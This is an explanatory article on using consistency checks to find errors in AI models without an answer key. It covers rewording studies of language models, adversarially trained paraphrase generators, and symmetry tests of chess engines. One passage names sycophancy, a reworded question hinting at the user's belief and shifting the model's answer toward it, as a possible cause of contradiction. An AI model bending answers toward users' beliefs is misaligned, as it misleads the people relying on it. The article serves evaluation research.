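# Can consistency checks find errors that a capable AI model would miss?

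## What is a consistency check, and what does a failed one prove?

A consistency check tests an AI model without an answer key. The tester asks the model two or more logically related questions and applies a fixed rule to see whether the answers can all be true together. If they cannot, the tester knows that at least one is wrong without knowing the right answer to any of the questions. Researchers have proposed these checks for answers that people cannot easily verify, such as forecasts of distant events, evaluations of chess positions by programs stronger than any human player, or judgments in disputed legal cases.

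Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, illustrate the idea with football. Suppose that a forecasting model gave Argentina a 50% chance of winning the 2026 World Cup. A team has to survive the group stage to win the tournament, so the model should also have given Argentina at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage. Had it answered 40%, one of the two forecasts would have been wrong, whatever Argentina went on to do. ("Wrong" needs a little care here, since nobody ever observes the true chance of a football result. It means that no coherent estimate of Argentina's chances could contain both numbers.)

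Their general definition runs as follows. Let f be the model and x₁, …, xₙ some inputs. Each input has a true answer, the ground truth, which exists even if nobody knows it. A rule has two parts: a relation P among inputs and a relation Q among answers, chosen so that whenever P holds among the inputs, Q must hold among the true answers. The model is consistent with the rule if, for all inputs,

P(x₁, …, xₙ) ⇒ Q(f(x₁), …, f(xₙ)).

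In the football case, P is "the event in x₁ cannot happen without the event in x₂", and Q is "the first probability is no larger than the second". People must be able to verify both relations, but they don't need to know any of the correct answers. A violation is a set of inputs that satisfies P but for which the model's answers don't satisfy Q. At least one of those answers must be false, because the true answers to inputs that satisfy P always satisfy Q.

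The definition of consistency covers all inputs, so a single violation proves that the model is inconsistent. Showing that it is consistent is much harder, because a tester can only try some of those inputs.

### Kinds of rule

The simplest rule is that two questions that ask the same thing must get the same answer. Fluri and colleagues pair a question on whether the Cavendish banana's share of world exports will fall below 50% by 2035 with a paraphrase of that question. Under the negation rule, the chance that women will make up over half of the US Senate in 2035 and the chance that they will make up half or less must add up to 100%. A monotonicity rule applies to quantities that can only change in one direction. The number of people who have ever climbed Mount Everest cannot fall, so a model's forecast for 2036 must be at least as high as its forecast for 2032.

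Rules about conditional probability constrain more answers at once. For any two events A and B, Bayes' rule requires that P(A given B) × P(B) = P(B given A) × P(A), because both sides equal the chance that A and B both happen. Suppose a model gives a 50% chance that a government falls next year, a 40% chance of an early election, and a 60% chance of an early election if the government falls. The chance of both is then 30%, so to be consistent, the model must give a 75% chance that the government falls, given an early election. An answer of 50% would look sensible by itself but contradict the other three.

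Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, use a definition of the same form, in which a relation R on inputs implies a relation S on outputs, and distinguish two large families. In an invariance, a change to the input, such as rewording, should not change the output. In an equivariance, the output should change in a known way; for example, negating a question should turn an answer of 30% into 70%. Invariances are more common in practice. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, collected 191 rules for language tasks from 44 earlier papers and found that the most common requirement by far was that the two outputs be equivalent, followed by the requirement that they differ.

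### What a violation leaves open

A violation does not show which answer is wrong. In one case that Cho and colleagues report, a version of GPT-4 had to judge whether a text implied that a man was performing. It answered "neutral" to one wording and "entailment" (yes, it follows) to a paraphrase. "Neutral" was correct, since the man could have been playing at home, but a person had to read the text to establish that. When no person can judge the answers, the tester knows only that the pair contains an error.

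A failed check also doesn't identify the cause of the inconsistency. The model may be guessing because it doesn't know the answer. It may know the answer but have misread one of the wordings, or one wording may have hinted at what the user believes and shifted the answer toward that belief (sycophancy). Some of the difference may come from randomness in how the model produces text.

The size of a contradiction gives only a minimum for the size of the errors behind it. If a model answers 30% to one wording of a question and 70% to another, the two errors add up to at least 40 percentage points whatever the true value is, so the larger error is at least 20 points. Both answers are off by 20 points if the true value is 50%, but they are off by 65 and 25 points if it is 95%.

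The same reasoning turns a rate of contradiction into a minimum rate of error. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions, each with one right answer and each asked in two wordings, and its two answers differ on 100 of the questions, or 10%. At least one answer in each of those 100 pairs is wrong, so at least 100 of the 2,000 answers, or 5%, are wrong. In general, a disagreement rate of d implies an error rate of at least d/2. More wordings can raise this minimum. If six out of ten wordings of a question get one answer and four get another, at least four of the ten answers are wrong, and six are wrong if the minority answer is right.

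The check cannot show that the error rate is low, because it gives the same result whether the answers in each of the 900 agreeing pairs are both right or both wrong. With yes-or-no questions, exactly one answer in each disagreeing pair is wrong, so the error rate in this example could be anywhere from 5% to 95%. With open questions, both answers in a disagreeing pair can be wrong, so the error rate could be as high as 100%. If a model never contradicts itself on rewordings, the floor is zero, and the check provides no information about the model's accuracy.

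Adding more kinds of rule helps less than you might hope. A forecaster that answers "50%" to every question passes the rewording check, the negation check, the World Cup check and Bayes' rule (both sides equal 0.5 × 0.5). Catching it takes another rule, such as that the chances of different countries winning the same tournament cannot add up to more than 100%. This forecaster would give any three countries a total of 150%. Pres and colleagues raise a practical version of this concern, that a model trained to be consistent could settle into overly cautious answers that trivially avoid contradiction.

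### An idea from software testing

Chen, Cheung and Yiu devised the method in *Metamorphic Testing* (1998), before language models existed, for ordinary programs whose correct output nobody knows. Conventional software testing assumes that testers have an "oracle", meaning some way to tell whether an output is right. Chen and colleagues pointed to cases where they have none. For example, when a program finds the shortest route between two points in a large network of two-way links, a tester can confirm that the route exists, but it may be infeasible to confirm that no shorter one does. The tester can still run the program again with the two points swapped. The shortest distance must be the same in both directions, so if the two results differ, the program has a bug.

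Another of their examples shows that such a test can reveal a bug that checking the answer directly would miss. A faulty program for solving systems of linear equations returns a correct solution for one system, and substituting the solution back into the equations confirms it. When two of the equations are swapped, which changes nothing mathematically, the program reports that there is no solution. Only this second, related input exposes the bug. Cho and colleagues saw the equivalent in language models. In about 11% of their tests, the model's first answer matched the label in the dataset but the two answers still broke the rule, which usually points to a fault in the answer to the altered input.

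Chen and colleagues also described the limits of a related technique, computer scientist Manuel Blum's program checkers, which verify a program's output while it runs. An output that the checker rejects is definitely incorrect, but acceptance does not guarantee correctness. Fluri and colleagues, who present their framework as an instance of metamorphic testing, likewise warn that passing simple consistency checks will not guarantee that a future model is correct.

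### Soundness and completeness

A consistency check is sound if every violation it reports is a real error, and complete if every error produces a violation. Fluri and colleagues prioritized soundness and accepted that they would find fewer errors. They mainly used rules that hold without exception and inspected the generated paraphrases by hand.

For a numerical program, soundness is easy to achieve. The square of x equals the square of −x, and no interpretation is needed. With language, someone has to decide whether two sentences mean the same thing, and whether two answers do. Cho and colleagues measured how often such checks raise false alarms. They applied 36 rules to three models (GPT-4, Llama 3.1 and Hermes 2, all now old) in roughly 560,000 tests, then examined 967 of the reported violations by hand and judged 62% to be real faults. The most common source of false alarms was a faulty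 change to the input, such as a simulated typing error that turned the "capital" of Chile into its "apitpul" while the rule still expected the same answer. Others came from comparing the answers. When asked how Charles I and Charles II were related, a model may answer "son" one time and "successor" the next, and both are right. The 62% is an average over rules, since the sample took three violations from each combination of model, task and rule, so the figure for any one rule can be much higher or lower.

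Their tests did poorly on completeness. Because they used datasets with known answers, they could count the tests in which the original answer was wrong but the rule still held, which were about 27% of the total. In another 10%, the original answer was wrong and the rule failed. The checks therefore flagged only about a quarter of the wrong original answers, though this estimate is rough because the answers were compared automatically.

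An unsound check also lowers the minimum error rate that disagreements can prove. If 10% of pairs disagree but up to 3% of all pairs do not ask the same thing, only 7% are certain to contain a mistake, and the minimum drops from 5% to 3.5%. This matters most for the strongest models, which have few real contradictions. In *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), five people reviewed about 1,250 pairs of questions that an automatic filter had judged for equivalence, and they agreed with the filter on 92% to 98% of them, depending on the dataset. For a set of school mathematics problems, the researchers then required GPT-5 to approve each rewording as well. The share of problems on which the original wording and the majority of rewordings led to different results barely changed for the small model Llama 3 8B, from 13.7% to 13.1%, but roughly halved for GPT-4.1-mini,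 from 2.7% to 1.4%. The drop for GPT-4.1-mini is only a dozen or so problems, and chance may explain part of it, but it fits the suspicion that bad rewordings cause a fair part of a good model's apparent inconsistency.

### Two things called consistency

Language models usually choose each word with some randomness, so the same question can get different answers. Agreement across samples means that a model gives the same answer when someone repeats a question. Consistency across questions means that its answers to different but logically related questions fit together. Many papers call agreement across samples "self-consistency", but Pres and colleagues use that word for coherence across different inputs.

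A model that always picks its most probable next word will, in principle, give the same answer every time it is asked the same question, but it may still change its answer when the wording changes. Faghih and colleagues tested models this way so that any difference in answers would come from the wording. They describe their results as complementary to those from repeated sampling, but not directly comparable.

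Confusing random variation with sensitivity to wording leads to false diagnoses. If a model answers a question "yes" 70% of the time and "no" 30% of the time, however anyone phrases it, asking twice will produce different answers with probability 2 × 0.7 × 0.3, or 42%. A tester who used two phrasings would see the same 42% and might blame the phrasing, which had no effect. At least one of two conflicting answers is wrong whatever the cause, but the remedies differ because averaging over several samples reduces random variation without removing a real sensitivity to wording.

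Repeating a test with the identical question helps separate random variation from real inconsistency. In the rewording test of Fluri and colleagues, each forecasting question came in four versions, and a violation counted as strong if any two forecasts were more than 20 points apart. They then asked the model one version four times. Random variation accounted for less than 20% of the strong violations, so most came from the wording. Cho and colleagues re-ran all of the roughly 99,000 tests that had failed, nine more times each. They found that 28% failed in all ten runs and 62% in at least six, and concluded that randomness is not a major concern. It may matter more than they suggest, because the other 38% failed in half the runs or fewer. They also did not re-run the tests that had passed, some of which had presumably passed by luck.

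### A rule is not a second opinion

People can also judge an answer they cannot verify by asking a second model whether it is right. The verdict then depends on what the second model has learned, and if both models learned the same mistake, the second will approve it. A consistency check requires less knowledge, because nobody has to know whether Argentina will win the World Cup to see that probabilities of 50% and 40% cannot both be right. Anyone who doubts the result can redo the comparison.

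In practice, researchers use models to build consistency checks because writing thousands of rewordings by hand is slow. Fluri and colleagues had GPT-4 write paraphrases for a test of GPT-4, and removed the invalid ones by hand. Cho and colleagues used Hermes 2 to write many of their altered inputs and also included it among the three models they tested, which they acknowledge as a possible source of bias. Faghih and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini to write rewordings and judge whether they kept their meaning, and tested the same model. Pres and colleagues propose letting language models judge whether two answers are consistent, arguing that this is much easier than producing consistent answers. That is probably true, and a person can spot-check these judgments without knowing the answer to either question, which isn't possible with a second model's opinion on a hard problem. But when a model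 decides whether P or Q holds, the soundness of the check depends on that model's judgment.

How useful consistency checks are for answers that humans can't verify depends on three further questions. Does a check find errors that the model would still miss if simply asked to look again? Can developers train a model to stop contradicting itself, and would that remove the errors or only the evidence of them? Is there any set of consistency rules that only correct answers can satisfy?

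## How often do language models contradict themselves when a question is reworded?

In 2021, Yanai Elazar and colleagues released ParaRel, a set of factual queries that each come in several wordings. They showed that the language models of the time often answered these inconsistently, according to Faghih and colleagues. Models are now far more accurate but still contradict themselves. Faghih and colleagues compared the grade of a model's answer to the original wording with the grade that most wordings of the same question received. For GPT-4.1, a 2025 model from OpenAI, the two grades differed on 3% of school maths problems and 14% of questions about obscure facts. Weaker models generally did worse, and deliberately searching for awkward wordings turns up many more failures. None of the studies below tested the leading models of 2026, so their figures may be too high for those models.

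Faghih and colleagues used four sets of questions: SimpleQA (short questions about obscure facts), TruthfulQA (questions that invite a popular misconception), GSM8K (school word problems) and MATH-500 (harder maths). For each rewording, the writing model followed a tip such as "reorder the clauses" or adopted a tone such as formal or casual. The researchers discarded rewordings that shared 80% or more of their words with the original, that GPT-4.1-mini judged to ask something different, or that failed a second automatic test requiring the original and the rewording to imply each other. On GSM8K this left about eight rewordings per problem. Answers to the factual questions could be right, wrong or "not attempted".

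These are the results for GPT-4.1:

| Dataset | Questions | Right, original wording | Right, average over wordings | Original grade differs from majority grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 1,040 | 38.3% | 37.4% | 13.9% |
| TruthfulQA | 405 | 76.3% | 73.7% | 9.1% |
| GSM8K | 970 | 94.0% | 89.7% | 3.1% |
| MATH-500 | 143 | 94.4% | 90.5% | 4.9% |

The fall from 94.4% to 90.5% is on MATH-500 and is based on only 143 problems. By majority grade, six of GPT-4.1's right answers became wrong and one wrong answer became right.

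Across the 13 models in the main comparison, the mismatch rate (the last column) was highest, at 23%, for the smallest models in Alibaba's Qwen 3 family. A model can also have a low rate because it rarely answers. Qwen 2.5 7B had a mismatch rate of only 1.8% on SimpleQA because it declined to answer 97% of the questions. Letting the Qwen 3 models reason at length before answering lowered the rate on some tasks. For the largest model, the rate fell from 6.2% to 2.1% on MATH-500 and from 13.7% to 9.5% on TruthfulQA, but it rose from 15.0% to 20.5% on SimpleQA, perhaps because reasoning cannot supply a fact that the model never learned.

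Some of these contradictions may be random variation. The models always picked the most probable next word, which should remove randomness, but commercial models can still vary slightly at that setting, and Faghih and colleagues did not repeat the original question to check. A small effect from rewording can also change the answer when a model is almost undecided. A model that puts 51% of its probability on one answer and 49% on another will give the first every time, until a rewording shifts the split to 49–51 and it gives the second. The test cannot distinguish this from a case where the new wording seriously misled the model. Near-ties probably don't explain all the contradictions, since *The Wording Effect* (Thakur, An and colleagues, 2026) reports that rewording also changes answers about which a model was confident.

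### Why the average hardly moves

Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly. When the questions are reworded, it gets 8 of those 80 wrong and 6 of the other 20 right. Its score falls only two points, to 78, even though 14 answers switched between right and wrong. The change in score reflects only the difference between gains and losses, so the score would stay at 80 if 20 right answers became wrong and 20 wrong answers became right.

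Something very close to this happened to GPT-4.1 on SimpleQA. The published percentages imply that, by majority grade, it lost about 45 right answers and gained about 46, so its score rose by 0.1 points. Roughly another 54 questions switched between a wrong answer and no attempt, which brings the total to the 13.9% in the table. Those last switches are not really contradictions, since "I don't know" is compatible with any answer, but the total also misses every case in which the model replaced one wrong answer with another.

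A tester without an answer key would notice those replacements, because a consistency check compares the answers. Faghih and colleagues also report that, on average, 93.6% of the wordings of a GSM8K maths problem got GPT-4.1's most common answer to that problem. If the rewordings didn't change the correct answer, at least 6.4% of the answers must have been wrong. The answer key showed that 10.3% were wrong. On MATH-500, the minimum error rate based on disagreement was 3.8%, and the true rate was 9.5%. Disagreement underestimated the error rate because the most common answer to some problems was wrong.

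Other groups also find that many answers change while average accuracy stays steady. In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025), Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues tested models on six wordings of multiple-choice benchmark questions and found that, on average, models gave more than one answer to 15% to 30% of the questions. Some small models, however, lose accuracy overall. In *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (2025), two models with 7 billion parameters lost 6 to 10 points on ARC, a set of school science questions, although some of their wrong answers became right.

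### At least one right, and all right

The gap in accuracy between original and reworded questions looks much larger if you count only the best or worst wording of each question. On SimpleQA, GPT-4.1 answered 38.3% of the original questions correctly, but it got 49.2% right in at least one wording and 25.0% right in all of them. On TruthfulQA, the figures were 76.3%, 85.7% and 58.5%.

Faghih and colleagues report two figures for the share of GSM8K problems that GPT-4.1 solved in every wording, 70.0% in one table and 87.2% in another. Only the lower one fits the rest of the data. GPT-4.1 solved 96.5% of the problems in at least one wording, so if it solved 87.2% in all of them, its grades varied on just 9.3% of problems. Even if the grades for each of those problems were split equally between right and wrong, less than 5% of all grades would be in the minority for their problem, but the paper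 reports 5.3%.

These best and worst cases depend heavily on the number of wordings, because each added wording gives a model another chance to succeed at least once and another chance to fail. Thakur and colleagues kept an average of 20 rewordings per problem and tested eight open-weight models (models that anyone can download). Microsoft's Phi-4 scored 93.4% on GSM8K in the original wording, 99.2% if one success was enough and 38.2% if every wording had to succeed. The lowest score is about what we would expect if each of 20 rewordings independently had a 4% or 5% chance of turning a right answer into a wrong one.

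Several models appear in both studies, and the results for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B show how much the method matters. It started at about 94% on GSM8K in each study, but kept 66.9% under the rewordings of Faghih and colleagues (from the more plausible table) and 38.0% under those of Thakur and colleagues. Thakur's group used more rewordings and changed the text more drastically. Some of their versions retold a maths problem for an artist or a chef, and others turned it into a string of questions.

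Thakur and colleagues also report that strong models lose more accuracy from rewording than they gain, while weak models often gain more than they lose. This is partly because a model that is right 95% of the time can gain at most 5 percentage points but has far more room to fall.

### Searching for the wording that fails

Tests with ordinary rewordings show roughly what ordinary users will encounter. Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination-R1*, instead trained a small model (3 billion parameters) to write rewordings that cause errors, mainly to produce training data that would make other models more consistent. In the first stage of training, the small model was rewarded for rewordings that kept a question's meaning, as judged by another model (DeepSeek-V3), and rewarded more if they differed from its other attempts. In the second stage, it was rewarded only if the rewording also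 changed a right answer to a wrong one.

They then tested other models, using only questions that each model had answered correctly in the original wording. A failure counted only if the judge accepted the rewording as equivalent. On TruthfulQA, Qwen 2.5 7B failed 46% of these questions when they were reworded once, and 86% when a failure on any of five rewordings counted. GPT-5, released in August 2025, did much better. Across three datasets, it failed 6% to 10% of the questions with one rewording and 15% to 26% with five.

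It would be natural to compare these yields with those of random rewording, but the paper has no such condition. Its baselines are untrained models that received the same instruction to write confusing versions, with devices such as double negatives and nested clauses. These are the results against Qwen 2.5 7B on TruthfulQA:

| Writer of the rewordings | Rewordings accepted as equivalent | Right answers broken by one | Broken by at least one of five |
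|---|---|---|---|
| Same 3B model, untrained | 64.7% | 30.3% | 72.1% |
| Trained generator | 87.5% | 45.5% | 85.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3, untrained | 97.7% | 50.8% | 84.5% |

Training helped the small model, but DeepSeek-V3 did better with a single attempt and without that training. Much of the small model's improvement seems to come from writing more usable rewordings rather than more damaging ones. If you divide the failures by the share of rewordings that were accepted, the untrained model broke about 47% of right answers and the trained one about 52%. This is a rough comparison, because the acceptance rates cover the whole dataset and the failures cover only the questions that Qwen 2.5 7B got right. Against Llama 3.1 8B, the same calculation gives a larger improvement, from about 53% to 63%.

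The closest comparison with ordinary rewording comes from Faghih and colleagues, who also tested Qwen 2.5 7B on TruthfulQA. For 42% of the questions that the model answered correctly in the original wording, its answer to at least one rewording received a different grade. The rate was roughly twice as high with five deliberately confusing rewordings, although the two research groups used different grading methods.

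Convoluted wording can make a question harder to read without changing its meaning, so some failures on convoluted questions may be reading errors that a tired person would make too. They still break the rule that equivalent questions must get the same answer, but they are weak evidence of how often a model contradicts itself in normal use.

### How much comes from faulty tests?

The main objection to all these numbers is that many of the contradictions may be false alarms, caused by faulty rewordings or faulty grading.

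The GSM8K results of Faghih and colleagues show signs of faulty rewordings. All 13 models, from a tiny Qwen model to GPT-4.1, lost between 3.3 and 6.4 points when scores were averaged over wordings. It would be odd for such different models to be about equally sensitive to wording, but all of them would fail on rewordings that had dropped a number or altered the problem. Human reviewers disagreed with the automatic filter on 7.6% of the GSM8K pairs they examined, which is enough to account for the entire fall.

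Faulty rewordings affect the "all right" score most. With eight rewordings per problem and 7.6% of them faulty, about half of all problems would contain at least one bad rewording if the faults were spread evenly. Not every fault changes the answer, but faults could account for much of GPT-4.1's drop from 94% to 70%. They affect the mismatch rate less, since one bad rewording in eight rarely changes the majority answer. In the stricter check with GPT-5 as a second judge, the mismatch rate fell from 3.1% to 2.0% for GPT-4.1 and from 2.9% to 2.1% for GPT-4o, but stayed at about 13% for the older GPT-3.5. GPT-4.1-mini's rate halved, so between half and three-quarters of the stronger models' mismatches remained. The researchers ran this stricter check only on GSM8K. It is probably less necessary for the factual datasets, since reviewers agreed with the filter on 97% of the SimpleQA pairs and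 98% of the TruthfulQA pairs.

The other two groups have weaker safeguards. Thakur and colleagues did not compare their automatic checks with human judgment. When they changed which models wrote, checked and graded, the average share of problems that went from right to wrong fell from 46% to as little as 34%. Their opening example is also doubtful. They turned a problem about the thickness of four books into a series of questions, and Phi-4 replied that it had insufficient information. The printed excerpt contains none of the measurements, and if the full version also left them out, Phi-4's reply was correct.

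Yu and colleagues had people check a sample of 100 questions. The reviewers accepted 83% of the generator's first rewordings, while DeepSeek-V3 accepted 87.5% across the whole dataset. That 4.5-point difference could be due to chance, given the small sample. But it is not much smaller than the 6.2% of correct answers that GPT-5 lost on TruthfulQA after a single rewording, so bad rewordings may account for part of GPT-5's failure rate there.

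Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, make the strongest case that sensitivity to prompts is largely an artefact of evaluation. They tested seven models with 12 prompt templates, which varied the instructions and layout around a question but not the question itself. Older evaluations often compare the probabilities that a model assigns to the answer options, or extract its answer with a fixed pattern. When graded by option probabilities, the accuracy of Google's Gemma 2 on ARC ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When another model judged whether the answers matched the correct one, the standard deviation was half a point.

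They make a good case that templates have little effect on average scores, but their data suggest otherwise for individual answers. An average can stay flat while many answers change, as in the example of 100 questions. They had people grade the answers to 300 questions under all 12 templates, and for 73% of the questions the answers were either all right or all wrong. They present this as evidence that templates have minimal impact, but the grade changed at least once on the other 27%, even though the wording of the questions themselves stayed the same. That share ranged from 12% on SimpleQA to 48% on GPQA, a set of very hard science questions.

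Hua and colleagues' SimpleQA result is also similar to that of Faghih and colleagues. Both groups tested GPT-4.1-mini, and its grades varied on 12% of questions when the instructions changed and on 18% when the questions did. Their results differ more on maths, where Hua and colleagues found variation on 32% of problems and Faghih and colleagues on under 8%. This may be because Hua and colleagues also changed the worked examples in the prompt.

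Faghih and colleagues had models grade the factual answers and treated equivalent numbers such as 0.25 and 1/4 as the same, so strict answer matching should not explain much of their result. It may inflate the inconsistency that Yu and colleagues measured on one of their datasets, PopQA, where an answer had to match the reference exactly. On PopQA, 50% of DeepSeek-R1's right answers were marked wrong after a single rewording, compared with 38% and 42% on the two datasets that a model graded.

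Allowing for all this, rewording a question probably changed whether a strong 2025 model answered correctly on about 2% of school maths problems and roughly a tenth of factual questions. The worst-case figures are much less reliable than these estimates.

### Does a right answer in another wording show that the model "knew"?

Faghih and colleagues treat the "at least one right" score as an approximate measure of what a model knows but does not reliably retrieve. They argue that a model is very unlikely to guess the right answer to an open-ended question by luck. Someone guessing the capital of France at random, for example, would have thousands of cities to choose from.

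But models don't guess at random from thousands of options. Suppose a model has narrowed a question down to four candidates and picks one more or less arbitrarily for each wording. Over nine wordings, it would be right at least once with probability 1 − 0.75⁹, or about 92%. It would know that the answer is one of the four, but most people would not say that it knew the answer.

When rewording a question turns a model's wrong answer into a right one, Thakur and colleagues describe this as a hidden capability. On MMLU, a benchmark of four-option exam questions, Mistral 7B answered 54.8% of questions correctly in the original wording and 92.4% correctly in at least one wording. The second score is close to meaningless for multiple-choice questions, because a random guesser with 20 tries at each question would exceed 99%.

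A better test is whether anyone can recover the supposed knowledge without an answer key. Taking the majority answer across rewordings made almost no difference for GPT-4.1 on SimpleQA. It got 38.4% right, compared with 38.3% for the original wording and 49.2% for the best wording. Faghih and colleagues also had models write their own rewordings before giving a single answer. Six of seven models got more answers right, though mostly by a small margin, and several simply attempted more questions. GPT-3.5 went from 9% right and 40% wrong to 12% right and 68% wrong. GPT-4.1's result was more encouraging, because its share of right answers rose by 2.4 percentage points with almost no increase in wrong ones.

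When a model gets a question wrong as originally worded but right in another wording, it can produce the right answer, and its failure on the original doesn't prove that it lacks the knowledge. But this doesn't show that the model favours the right answer over the wrong ones, and a person without the answer key would need it to. A right answer to the original wording doesn't show this either. GPT-4.1 answered 38.3% of the SimpleQA questions correctly as written, and on about a third of those it failed in at least one other wording.

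## Can simple rules expose errors in systems stronger than the people checking them?

The rewording tests in the previous section used questions with known answers, so an answer key would have exposed the same errors. Consistency checks matter more for tasks without an answer key. Fluri and colleagues applied them to judging chess positions, forecasting and deciding legal cases. Only the chess engines were stronger than people. The checks found real errors in the engines' judgments, including a blunder that loses a game, but large contradictions were rare and most of the small ones probably don't change who wins. The language models used for the other two tasks date from 2023 or earlier and are now obsolete. In forecasting, they contradicted themselves far more often than the chess engines did, and newer models still do.

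### Four rules for chess

Leela Chess Zero is a chess program that plays far better than any human. For each position, it estimates the result for the player whose turn it is, as a number from −1 to 1. A certain win is 1, a draw is 0 and a certain loss is −1. No human can tell whether 0.31 is the right number for a position in the middle of a game, even though anyone can see who won once the game is over.

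Fluri and colleagues tested Leela with four rules that a beginner could apply:

- **Forced move.** Sometimes a player has only one legal move, for example when the king is in check and can escape to only one square. Playing it cannot change who is winning, so the evaluations before and after should match. (Their signs differ, because it is now the opponent's turn.)
- **Board symmetry.** Pawns move in one direction, and castling depends on where the king and rook started. In a position with no pawns and no castling, the orientation of the board doesn't matter, so rotating or reflecting it should leave the evaluation unchanged.
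- **Mirrored colours.** If White and Black swap positions and turns, the player to move faces the same situation as before.
- **Recommended move.** The evaluation already assumes good play by both sides, so it should stay about the same after the engine's own preferred move.

For three of the rules, the researchers used 400,000 middle-game positions from master-level games. Positions without pawns are rare in such games, so for the symmetry rule they generated 200,000 at random, with four pieces on each side. They rotated and reflected each of these boards in several ways and recorded the largest difference.

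| Rule | Positions | Differ by over 0.05 | Over 0.25 | Over 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board symmetry | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Recommended move | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Forced move | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Mirrored colours | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |

If the chance of a draw stays the same, a difference of 0.05 in evaluation means a difference of 2.5 percentage points in winning probability, and a difference of 0.5 means 25 points. Leela's evaluations differed by more than 0.5 on about 180 of the 200,000 symmetric positions.

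The symmetry row in the table takes the largest difference among several versions of each board, while the colour row compares only two, so the table doesn't show that Leela handles rotation 50 times worse than a swap of colours. The symmetric positions are also artificial, and Leela may be worse at positions that hardly ever occur in games.

### The blunder

In one position from a master-level game, with Black to move, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended moving a rook to e8. After the researchers played that move, Leela put Black's chance of winning at 0%.

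The rule shows only that the two evaluations are inconsistent. In this case we can tell which one was wrong, because the rook move lets White checkmate. Leela evaluates a position by the best move it has found, so the 68% was an evaluation of the rook move. Black may have had a better move and a good position all along. This is the most convincing result in the chess experiments because the error affected Leela's choice of move as well as the number it reported.

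The recommended-move rule is not exact, however, because an engine's evaluation is an estimate that has to approach the final result as the game goes on. Suppose Leela rates a position at 0.4 and wins 60 half-moves later (a half-move is one move by one player). Its evaluation must rise by 0.6, or 0.01 per half-move on average, even if both sides play perfectly. Fluri and colleagues put this drift at roughly 1/N, where N is the number of half-moves left, and say that they do not regard it as failure. With 20 half-moves left, 1/N is 0.05, so some of the 19.5% in the table may be legitimate, but this drift can't explain a fall from 68% to zero.

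### More search, and guided search

In the main tests, Leela looked ahead by examining 400 possible future positions. When the researchers raised this to 3,200, the share of recommended moves that changed the evaluation by more than 0.05 fell from 19.5% to 6.5%, a factor of 3. The share that changed it by more than 0.25 fell by a factor of 6.6. Fluri and colleagues call this improvement slow because the engine was doing eight times as much work, but for the larger contradictions the improvement is almost proportional to the extra work. At 1,600 positions or more, they found no change above 0.75 in the sample. They published this comparison only for the recommended-move rule.

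Fluri and colleagues also tested two versions of Stockfish, another superhuman engine. One evaluates positions with a neural network and the other with formulas written by human experts. They gave each version enough search to score evenly against Leela over at least 1,000 games, which took about 81,000 positions for the neural version and 4.1 million for the formula version. With these search budgets, the formula version was more consistent on most measures. When it was also limited to 81,000 positions, it was about as inconsistent as the neural version on recommended moves and mirrored colours, about twice as inconsistent on forced moves and over three times as inconsistent on board symmetry. They take this as slight evidence that search matters more for consistency than evaluation quality, although the results on forced moves and symmetry suggest that evaluation matters too.

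Random sampling is an inefficient way to find rare failures, so they also tried breeding them. A program started with 1,000 random pawnless boards and scored each by how much Leela's evaluation changed when the board was rotated by 180°. It kept the boards with the biggest changes, swapped pieces between them, altered them slightly and repeated the process for up to 20 generations before starting afresh. They compared 50,000 positions from this search with 50,000 random ones, with Leela examining 1,600 positions each time:

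| Search method | Differ by over 0.05 | Over 0.25 | Over 0.5 | Over 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 15.0% | 0.4% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Guided, run 1 | 8.9% | 1.0% | 0.2% | 0.09% |
| Guided, run 2 | 8.8% | 1.2% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| Guided, run 3 | 8.5% | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.08% |

The paper highlights that guided search found up to nine times more failures. That ratio comes from the last column for the first run, and the ratio for the second run was about two. Both ratios are uncertain because 0.01% of 50,000 is only about five positions. The bred boards also descend from one another, so many of the failures may be variations on the same weakness. Guided search found fewer small differences, possibly because it used only one rotation.

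### Does it matter if the engine still wins?

An engine picks a move by comparing the alternatives, so if it overrates all of them by the same amount, it still picks the right one. A small contradiction between two evaluations is therefore weak evidence of how well the engine plays.

Large contradictions are too rare to make an engine lose many games, so an engine can produce them and still beat every human. When Leela searched 400 positions, playing its recommended move changed its evaluation by more than 0.5 in 0.03% of cases. An engine that makes 40 moves per game in positions like these would do this in about one game in 80, and not every case would be a losing blunder.

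A comparison of Leela and Stockfish supports the same conclusion. The neural version of Stockfish was as strong as Leela, but its evaluations of mirrored positions differed by more than 0.05 in 25% of cases, compared with 0.4% for Leela. Stockfish's contradictions are exaggerated because it reports a certain win once winning is likely enough, while Leela does so only after finding a forced checkmate. This difference in scale is unlikely to explain the whole gap, which is about sixtyfold.

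*Re-evaluating Metamorphic Testing of Chess Engines* (Martin, Khelladi and colleagues, 2025) presents the strongest objection, concluding that such tests are not yet an effective way to find faults in Stockfish. Méndez and colleagues had applied similar symmetry rules to Stockfish in 2023, with a search only 10 half-moves deep. When Martin and colleagues repeated that study under the same conditions, they found the same contradictions. With positions from real games and deeper searches, Stockfish became much more consistent, and for any given position the contradictions disappeared beyond a certain depth. The main cause was the order in which Stockfish tries moves. Transforming the board changes that order, which can alter the result of a search that stops early, so Martin and colleagues call the behaviour "not a bug, but a feature".

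They are right that a developer would find nothing to repair. But the contradiction still proves that at least one of the evaluations was wrong, whatever the cause. In their opening example, Stockfish searched 20 half-moves deep from a position in a game by the Norwegian grandmaster Magnus Carlsen and gave one side an advantage of 0.66 pawns. On the mirrored board, it gave the same side 2.17 pawns, which is a winning advantage. Someone using Stockfish to study that game would want to know this, and the obvious response would be to let it search for longer. Their complaint about unrealistic positions applies to only one of the four rules in Fluri and colleagues, since the other three used positions from master games.

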